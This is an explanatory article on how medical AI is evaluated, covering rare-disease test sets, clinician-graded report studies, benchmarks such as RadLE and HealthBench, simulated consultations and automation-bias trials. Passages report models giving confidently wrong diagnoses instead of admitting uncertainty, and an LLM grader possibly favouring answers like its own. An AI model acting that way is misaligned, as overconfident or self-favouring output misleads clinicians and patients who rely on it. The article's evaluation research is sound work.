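A hospital that took chest X-rays of 100,000 new patients a year would need 30 years to find 300 whose organs are in mirror image.

Testers can reach 300 cases much sooner by combining many diseases, but the result then applies to the mixture as a whole. Suppose a model always misses 50 diseases out of 7,000 and always recognises the rest. If the test has one case each of 300 diseases chosen at random, the model has about an 11% chance of a perfect score, even though it would miss every patient with one of those 50 diseases.

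False alarms are an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million people for a condition that affects one in 10,000. It finds 99 of the 100 people who have the condition but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who do not. Only about 1% of its positive results (99 of 10,098) are correct.

A screening tool that flags about 10,000 people out of a million could still be useful if there is a cheap and harmless second test, since only those 10,000 would need it. For half of the positive results to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.99%. By the rule of three, confirming that specificity would require testing about 30,000 people without the condition and getting no false positives. Evaluating a screening tool for a rare condition may therefore require far more patients without the condition than with it.

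### Where the rare cases can come from

No single hospital can supply enough cases of most rare diseases, some of which it might see once in a decade, so researchers pool cases. The collection used by Reese and colleagues holds 5,213 patients with 378 genetic diseases from 726 publications. But that averages about seven patients per publication, and patients described together may be relatives or share the same doctors. Such patients provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients, so the rule of three would make a perfect result look more certain than it is.

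Zhao and colleagues point out that published cases also tend to be well documented and easier to recognise. Models may also have trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues judged this kind of leakage a high risk in 18 of the 19 evaluations they combined. They found no study that had tested a system on new patients as they came in.

Scores also depend on the mix of diseases in a benchmark. Language models ranked the correct disease first in 52.0% of cases on a benchmark where 29.3% of diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and in 21.7% of cases on a benchmark where 52.8% of diseases are that rare. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Reporting results separately for each level of rarity would at least keep results on more familiar diseases from hiding results on the others.

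Hospitals can also search their own records. The review *Reimagining care of people living with rare diseases with artificial intelligence* describes a search in which Cohen and colleagues ranked patients by how closely their notes resembled a typical case of a rare enzyme deficiency. The search showed that doctors could have suspected some confirmed or likely cases years earlier.

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a team of AI agents that would search a hospital's entire records for possible rare diseases. Searches like these find patients whose notes resemble known cases. They are more likely to leave out patients who have unusual symptoms or whose doctors never suspected a rare disease, so a model tested only on the patients found will seem to miss fewer people than it does.

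An enriched test set contains a much higher share of rare cases than a clinic would see. In AdversarialAnatomyBench, for example, half of the images are atypical. Enrichment gives a usable estimate of sensitivity from a few hundred cases, and testers can then calculate the positive predictive value for the real frequency of the disease, as with RareLens. That calculation also requires an accurate estimate of specificity, which depends on the ordinary cases in the set. If these are all healthy volunteers, the model never has to distinguish the rare disease from common ones that resemble it, and the test will overestimate its specificity.

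Synthetic cases avoid the need to search for real ones. A tester could add a sixth finger to an ordinary X-ray of a hand, keeping the rest of the image the same, and check whether the model's count changes. But Mayer and colleagues warn that the shortage of real examples may make it hard to produce realistic synthetic ones. An image generator trained on few images of fused kidneys may draw them badly, or the model being tested may respond to traces of the editing instead of the anatomy. A thousand images generated from ten real patients still represent only ten patients, so synthetic cases are better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often a model would miss the condition in a clinic.

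## Assessment led by clinicians

A hospital that has gathered suitable cases still needs someone to judge the model's answers. An answer key works for multiple-choice questions but not for written reports, because two reports can share hardly any words and lead to the same treatment, or differ only in "left" and "right" and lead to different ones. Clinicians can judge these reports, but developers do not always ask them to. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, checked 13 studies of medical image-and-text models from 2020 to 2024 and found that only four used human experts to evaluate the output. They picked the 13 as examples, so the proportion across the field may differ.

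### What clinicians decide

Clinicians start with the intended use, because it determines which errors are acceptable. If a radiologist will correct every draft report, a missed old rib fracture takes a few seconds to fix. But a missed collapsed lung could kill someone if an emergency doctor acts on the draft at night. Clinicians also set the reference standard, write the scoring criteria and grade the severity of errors, as in the harm-weighted tests described earlier.

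*RESPClinBench* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians built a benchmark on lung disease. Three respiratory physicians reconstructed the course of each illness from hospital data, wrote a question and a reference answer, and split the answer into actions that a good response should include. A senior specialist then checked every case and settled disagreements. The team dropped cases that remained ambiguous, which makes the scoring more reliable but removes some of the cases on which doctors most need advice.

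Cardiologists who use AI to read angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries, have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one blocked artery. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* (Harrabi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepCORO-CLIP, which writes reports on these videos. The model reports a serious narrowing when it estimates the probability to be at least 50%. At this threshold, it catches 51% of serious narrowings in the left main artery, and 68% of its alarms are correct. At a lower threshold, it catches 87%, but only 32% of its alarms are correct.

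Hospitals often use their old reports as the reference standard because they already have them. Harrabi and colleagues tested this shortcut by having expert readers reassess 965 lesions in 662 angiograms. The original reports had identified only 47% of the lesions that the experts counted as positive. A model scored against those reports would be marked wrong for finding real disease that the first doctor had missed.

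### How a grading study works

The first step is to take consecutive cases from the hospital that will use the tool, meaning every eligible patient from a stated period. If staff pick the cases, they tend to pick memorable ones. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 1,037 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day, and kept the 478 who had a fever or respiratory symptoms. The CT is a much better reference standard than a second look at the X-ray. But doctors order CTs for patients they are worried about, so the sample was probably sicker than the usual emergency patients, and only 78 of the CTs were normal.

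Next, the graders must not know who wrote each report. Three chest radiologists in the Seoul study saw each X-ray with six reports in random order, five from AI models and one from the patient's record. Blinding is hard to maintain. The typical human report was five words long and the typical MedGemma report was 275, so the graders could probably guess which was which.

At least two graders should score each report independently, and a third can settle their disagreements. Lim and colleagues instead had all three radiologists score every report and kept all the scores, which preserves the disagreements but leaves no final score for any single report. This gave 1,434 ratings per source from 478 patients, so the statistical analysis had to account for multiple ratings per patient.

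The last requirement is to grade human reports in the same way, because a model's error rate can look disqualifying without that comparison. The radiologists found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 16.8% of ratings of MedGemma's reports and 13.9% of ratings of the hospital's own reports.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who accept most reports will often agree by luck. Suppose each accepts 82 of 100 reports at random. They will both accept about 67 and both reject about three, so they will agree on about 70. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds this:

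kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the graders actually agree on 85 of the 100 reports, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. They have achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Harrabi and colleagues had two cardiologists judge angiogram reports without knowing whether DeepCORO-CLIP or a doctor had written them. On the 77 angiograms that both assessed, they agreed 84% of the time about whether the report was usable, but kappa was only 0.17. For example, these figures could result if one cardiologist rejected ten reports and the other rejected six, with only two in common. The study therefore shows roughly how many reports a cardiologist would reject, but it doesn't establish which reports are bad.

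Kappa can be low even when graders are careful. When nearly all the reports are good, the agreement expected by chance is high, and a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. Studies should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

### Blinded grading of imaging reports

These are the main results from Seoul, as percentages of ratings. A report counted as acceptable if it needed at most minor changes.

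| Source of report | Unacceptable, significant miss | Acceptable | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead, a commercial model, outperformed the hospital's radiologists, including the fully trained ones. The result is impressive, but the comparison may overstate the model's advantage. A national strike had left the fully trained radiologists with extra work, and at least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

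AIRead's 0.3% hallucination rate covers only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Lim and colleagues did not count false findings as hallucinations. AIRead reported cloudy areas in the lungs of 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, while the radiologists did so for 33.

The cardiologists rated DeepCORO-CLIP's reports usable in 76% of assessments, compared with 88% for reports by the doctors who had performed the angiograms. Invented findings were about equally common in both (17% and 14%). The AI's main problem was omission, and most of its unacceptable reports left out a serious narrowing near the start of a major artery.

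Other studies have had mixed results. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which graders accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a blinded study of lower-back MRI, the radiologists' reports scored higher on nearly every criterion.

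Ratings also depend on the mix of cases. Sellergren and colleagues found that experts rated 68% of MedGemma's reports on normal X-rays as at least equal to the originals, but only 49% of its reports on abnormal ones. The same model would therefore be rated higher in a screening service, where most X-rays are normal, than on a ward of sick patients.

The choice of grader also affects the result. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, showed ten clinicians the concluding summaries of 200 cancer CT reports. Radiologists clearly disliked the summaries from a general-purpose model, while the oncologists, who use such summaries to plan treatment, had no significant preference. The radiologists may have noticed errors that the oncologists could not see, or they may have cared about conventions that make no difference to treatment. The same graders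 can also answer differently depending on whom the report is for. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians preferred the radiologists' original reports in 74% of assessments but thought the AI's simplified versions would suit patients better in 81%.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Graded reports show how a model does on ordinary work, while *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tests hard cases. For the first version, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected images from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 with a single clear diagnosis. Each reader named one diagnosis per image. Blinded experts gave 1 point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

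Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. The case selection somewhat favored the radiologists, because both people choosing the cases had to have seen each kind of case in the previous five years. The prompt also told the models to give no explanation and express no uncertainty, so they could not decline to answer.

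Datta and colleagues ran each model three times and compared the scores with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a half-point difference less than a full-point one. They rated Claude's consistency as poor. But a model that scores zero on almost every case will get the same score on repeat runs almost every time, and can still have a low kappa for the reason given above.

The ranking changed within three months. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web version and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The team had kept the cases private, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The web version beat the trainees by only three points out of 50, which could easily be due to chance, but its improvement on GPT-5 was much larger.

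RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether readers recognize when they don't know the answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers state their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A reader who is right about 120 cases and wrong about 80, always with full confidence, gets 400 points. One who is right about 110 and wrong about 30 with the same confidence, and answers "I don't know" to the other 60, gets 800.

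Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models and nearly matched the radiologists, so much of the gap in scores comes from confident mistakes. Models with extra medical training did especially badly because many answered nearly every case and were often wrong. Some of the models already have successors, and the team plans to add new models as they appear.

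### HealthBench and its professional version

Most medical conversations have no single right answer, unlike the cases in RadLE. OpenAI's HealthBench, a text-based benchmark, therefore grades answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that physicians write for each conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points. For a message about chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for advising an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for suggesting that the patient drive to hospital. An answer that advised an ambulance but also suggested driving, and did not ask when the pain began, would get 2 of the 15 available points.

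The benchmark has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

OpenAI's scores for its own models vary widely with the choice of conversations and criteria. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2% on the full set, 46.2% on a set of hard conversations and 95.7% on a version that uses only criteria confirmed by at least two physicians. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on that last version and zero on the hard set. Models already seem to meet most of the criteria on which physicians agree.

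In April 2026, OpenAI released the HealthBench Professional benchmark alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark covers medical consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. Physicians wrote the benchmark's conversations, and OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

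That is a demanding comparison, and it shows that the model can write better answers than doctors by doctors' own criteria. But OpenAI both designed the test and sells the product. It also chose examples that were difficult for its own models, which makes the scores hard to compare with those of competitors. Answers earn points for each rubric item they cover, so a long answer has an advantage over a short one that a busy doctor would prefer. LLM Reference lists a length-adjusted score as the standard measure for HealthBench Professional, which should reduce that advantage.

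### Fluent answers that leave things out

RESPClinBench, published in August 2026, offers a way to check whether good writing raises scores. It has 196 cases of lung nodules, each with a CT image, and 427 text-only cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen models, answered every case. Each answer received one score for the share of the physicians' listed actions it included and another for overall quality, which a language model assigned using a clinical rubric.

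The final score is the average of the two, so the published averages and gaps imply these figures:

| | Quality score | Actions covered | Gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 79.4 | 60.0 | 19.4 | 0.22 |
| COPD | 84.3 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 0.09 |

On the COPD cases, the answers scored well for overall quality but left out almost half of the actions on the physicians' lists. The weak correlation between the two scores is stronger evidence that the judge was too generous than the gap between them. If both scores measured good care, answers that covered more actions should usually have received higher quality scores. The gap is harder to interpret because a quality mark and a checklist percentage are different scales. The physicians' lists may also have included optional steps, and answers that only implied an action got no credit for it.

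Clarity and usability got the highest marks on the rubric in both sets. The weakest areas were treatment plans for nodules and non-drug measures for COPD, such as rehabilitation and vaccination. Fluency can make up for missing actions when the two scores are simply averaged, although Bian and colleagues write that weighting them equally prevents this. An answer with 90 for quality and 50 for coverage gets the same 70 as one with 70 for both.

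A total score can also hide safety problems. The automated judge flagged unsupported image findings in 31.9% of the nodule answers, yet those answers scored only 4.6 points lower on average than the rest. GPT-5.4 came third on the COPD cases but had the highest rate of medication-safety flags, at 40%.

A language model produced the quality scores, so they do not show that doctors are as easily impressed. The Seoul study suggests that doctors can tell clear writing from accurate reporting when they have the image and score each one separately. They judged Lingshu's language clear in 88% of ratings but found unacceptable misses in 43%. Lingshu missed all nine collapsed lungs in the sample, which a doctor could not have known from its text alone.

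### The limits of a panel

Clinicians disagree most about matters of taste. In the Seoul study, agreement on clarity was low, partly because one radiologist consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists. Korean X-ray reports are usually very short, and radiologists from a country with longer reports might have scored MedGemma higher. A hospital elsewhere would need its own panel, both because reporting styles differ and because all three graders co-authored the study.

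Panel members can agree and still be wrong, because they often share the same training. In the test of health equity described earlier, most physicians failed to flag a false belief about skin thickness. Panel members are also limited by what the image shows. CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 of the Seoul patients, but none of the radiologists' reports mentioned it, probably because small amounts rarely show on an X-ray. Graders who had only the X-ray could not have marked this as an omission.

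Patients have priorities that a panel of specialists may not consider, such as whether a report will frighten them or whether they can afford the follow-up it recommends. In the breast-imaging study, both patients and physicians gave their views, but most grading studies rely on doctors alone. A panel from one teaching hospital may also misjudge the needs of rural patients or people who speak another language.

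Assessment by clinicians also takes a lot of time. Six reports on each of 478 patients, with three specialists grading each report, make 8,604 assessments. At two minutes each, that would take about 287 hours, and a new version of the model could make the results out of date.

### Language models as graders

Cost is the main reason to grade with a language model. The model can mark thousands of answers overnight and apply the same criteria to all of them. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

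This is less reassuring if the physicians often disagreed with each other, because a grader can then match them and still be wrong about many answers. Like the grader in the rare-disease test described earlier, GPT-4.1 may also favour answers that resemble its own, and the HealthBench answers it graded included its own.

Language models do much better when the task is limited. Harrabi and colleagues used one to extract the severity of each narrowing from written reports at a second hospital. Two cardiologists checked 4,248 of these labels, and their agreement with the model on serious narrowings was high (kappa between 0.91 and 0.93). Finding a stated fact in a text is far easier than deciding whether a treatment plan is good, which the judge in RESPClinBench had to do. Bian and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's marks or safety flags and those of clinicians, so the 31.9%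 is also a language model's estimate.

A hospital can combine grading by a language model with grading by clinicians. Suppose a model marks 1,000 draft reports and rejects 100. Radiologists recheck all 100 and confirm that 70 are unacceptable. They also recheck a random 90 of the 900 that passed and find three unacceptable reports, which suggests about 30 among the 900. The estimated total is 100 unacceptable reports, or 10%, and the radiologists have read 190 reports instead of 1,000.

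Rechecking only some of the reports that passed saves work but leaves some uncertainty, because with three bad reports out of 90, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If missed errors could be fatal, the radiologists would need to recheck many more of them.

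## Simulated consultations and trials of how people use the models

Clinicians who grade a finished report can judge what a model wrote, but not how a patient or doctor would use the model. A patient may leave out an important symptom, and a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. Researchers study this by staging consultations with actors, or by giving people a model and recording what they decide.

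### Why a better model may not lead to better decisions

Suppose a model gives one diagnosis per case and a doctor makes the final decision. Their accuracy together is

*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* is the share of its correct diagnoses that the doctor accepts, and *r* is the share of its errors that the doctor replaces with the right diagnosis. If a model is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept 80% of its correct diagnoses and fix 30% of its errors, they reach 75% together. If a weaker model is right 80% of the time, but doctors accept 95% of its correct diagnoses and fix half of its errors, they reach 86%. A benchmark measures only *a*.

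*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomised studies that measured physicians alone, physicians with AI, and the AI alone:

| Task and model | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing patients, five written cases, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing ten possible diagnoses, 302 published cases, a version of PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

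*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than physicians at diagnosis, but giving them access to it raised their score by only two points. In the study of patient management, GPT-4 scored eight points higher than physicians and raised their score by seven. The model's lead over physicians alone would have suggested that it helps more with diagnosis. The GPT-4 studies used very few cases, so a different selection might have changed this pattern.

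### AMIE and the patient actors

AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations, worked alone in all three AMIE studies described here. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared a version based on PaLM 2 with 20 primary care physicians. The study adapted a common medical exam in which candidates hold consultations with trained actors. Actors in Canada and India played patients from 159 scenarios. In each scenario, the actor consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which.

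AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the physicians. It ranked the correct diagnosis in its top three in 90% of scenarios, compared with 76% for the physicians. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the physicians made things up, or in whether they referred patients for more urgent care when they should have.

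Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations to find out where its advantage came from. AMIE diagnosed patients about as accurately from these transcripts as from its own interviews. Its advantage therefore came from interpreting patients' answers better than the physicians did, rather than from asking better questions.

The set-up put the physicians at a disadvantage. They could not see, hear or examine the patient. They rarely hold live consultations by text and had only two practice sessions, while Google had trained AMIE on simulated conversations of this kind. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have made them seem more caring and helped the actors guess which consultations were with the AI.

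The choice of scenarios may also have helped AMIE. Only ten of the 159 were designed around patients with no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care is ruling out disease. The accuracy score depended on whether the right disease was on the list, so a system could also suggest several frightening diseases to every patient without lowering its score.

### Consultations with images

Google then built a multimodal version of AMIE on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025) describes a study with 105 scenarios in which actors could upload images such as skin photographs during the chat. The journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the images also included heart tracings and clinical documents, and that AMIE's first three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of scenarios, compared with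 68% for 19 primary care physicians.

Specialists also rated AMIE's interpretation of the images more highly than the physicians', and AMIE reported findings that were not in the images about as often as the physicians did. This test is more realistic than an image benchmark because AMIE had to ask for an image when it needed one, whereas the models in the mirage experiments described images they did not have. But the actors uploaded images prepared for the scenario, and a parent's photo of a rash taken in poor light would be a harder test.

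Saab and Freyberg also compared two versions of AMIE using simulated patients and an automated grader. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 59% of cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 65% with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 59% is far below the 80% from the study with actors. Differences in the cases or the grading may explain the gap, but it would be unwise to treat a score from simulated patients as an estimate of how the system would do with people.

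### What happened when the public used chatbots

AMIE was built to conduct interviews, and the actors it interviewed knew their scripts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, instead tested ordinary chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem as if it were their own. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

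The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions for each of the ten scenarios.

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

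| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

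Some of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the models enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The larger drop came after the model had made a correct suggestion. Averaged over the three models, the figure fell by 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

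The fall from about 95% to 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants usually gave only one or two. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each scenario had a single right answer. The models alone chose the right level 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

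The models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. A person with a real headache would not have to pick out the symptoms from a page of text, but might be too frightened or confused to describe them well.

### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions to check whether they could have foreseen the result without recruiting participants. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

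The study also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

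One reason may be that simulated patients are too cooperative. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on exam cases. Their accuracy changed by at most six points when they had to interview an ordinary simulated patient instead of reading the case, but it dropped markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. Researchers can make simulated patients more difficult, but they need real conversations to know which difficulties to add.

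### Letting the model lead the interview

Doctors do not rely on patients to know what is relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more accurate when it interviews the user. Through Google's Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a system built on Gemini. One version let the user steer the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose what to ask.

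This is good evidence, from people with real symptoms, that some of the failure in the Oxford trial was avoidable. But Breda and colleagues could check the system's answers only for the 1,228 participants (9%) who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and they could not verify those reports. They also scored the system's list of five possible diagnoses, not what users understood or did next, which is where the Oxford participants had the most trouble.

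### Automation bias and how to measure it

Doctors should be better than the public at judging a model's suggestions, and hospitals often count on this when they promise that a clinician will review every output. The main threat to that safeguard is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. It can lead a radiologist to confirm a false alarm, or to stop looking because the software found nothing.

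To measure it, researchers give clinicians advice that they know to be wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 27 radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

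| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps, like the drops for the hip-fracture models, combine benefit and harm, so measuring the harm alone requires a comparison with unaided reading. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports such a comparison, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

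Experience seems to protect readers somewhat from wrong suggestions, but the two studies differ on how much. The aneurysm study had too few readers to show that experts are unaffected, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Whether a clinician's review makes a model safe

An overlooked cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the AI's result made them less attentive.

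Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists still found 71% of those ten, about three would get past both. If they found only 39%, about six would. Their review would still catch about four of the ten, but a hospital that assumed they would read as carefully as before would miss about twice as many cancers as it expected.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from GPT-4, a generalist model. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 published cases, each with a CT or MRI image. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The table's last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

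| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 alone | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who received the ranked list followed GPT-4's errors most often, even though the list resembles the way doctors are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering anything else.

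The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than it looks in the table. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the groups saw different wrong diagnoses. When the researchers counted only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

A reviewer also has to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists agreed with at least 91% of its correct diagnoses, so they were right in at least about 73% of all cases by agreeing with it. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below 80%. The radiologists followed only 30% of GPT-4's errors, but by the formula at the start of this section, they can have corrected little more than a third of them.

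In an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not reduce the harm from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure with AI predictions, about half of them with explanations as well. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If a model were biased in this way for one patient in ten, average accuracy would still rise by about 2.8 points, and a hospital that looked only at the average would not notice that those patients were worse off.

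Bad AI advice can mislead even physicians who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other advice with serious errors inserted. The group given the errors scored significantly lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show that bad advice can be worse than no AI, although *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites it as evidence for that claim.

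A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. This should protect their independence, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came early and hardly helped once doctors had formed a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while physicians were still talking to the patient and also found signs of overreliance.

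*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some contrary evidence from a trial with real patients. Doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, so they were probably not copying it. The comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment. To claim that staff review makes its model safe, a hospital would have to insert known errors into a realistic set of cases and count how many its staff catch at their normal working speed.

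### Who took part

Bean and colleagues recruited groups that matched the UK population on several characteristics and published a breakdown by sex. But they required participants to speak English and recruited them online, which excluded many of the people most likely to struggle with a chatbot. Tu and colleagues write that their study of AMIE could not properly assess fairness. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for patients with low English literacy.

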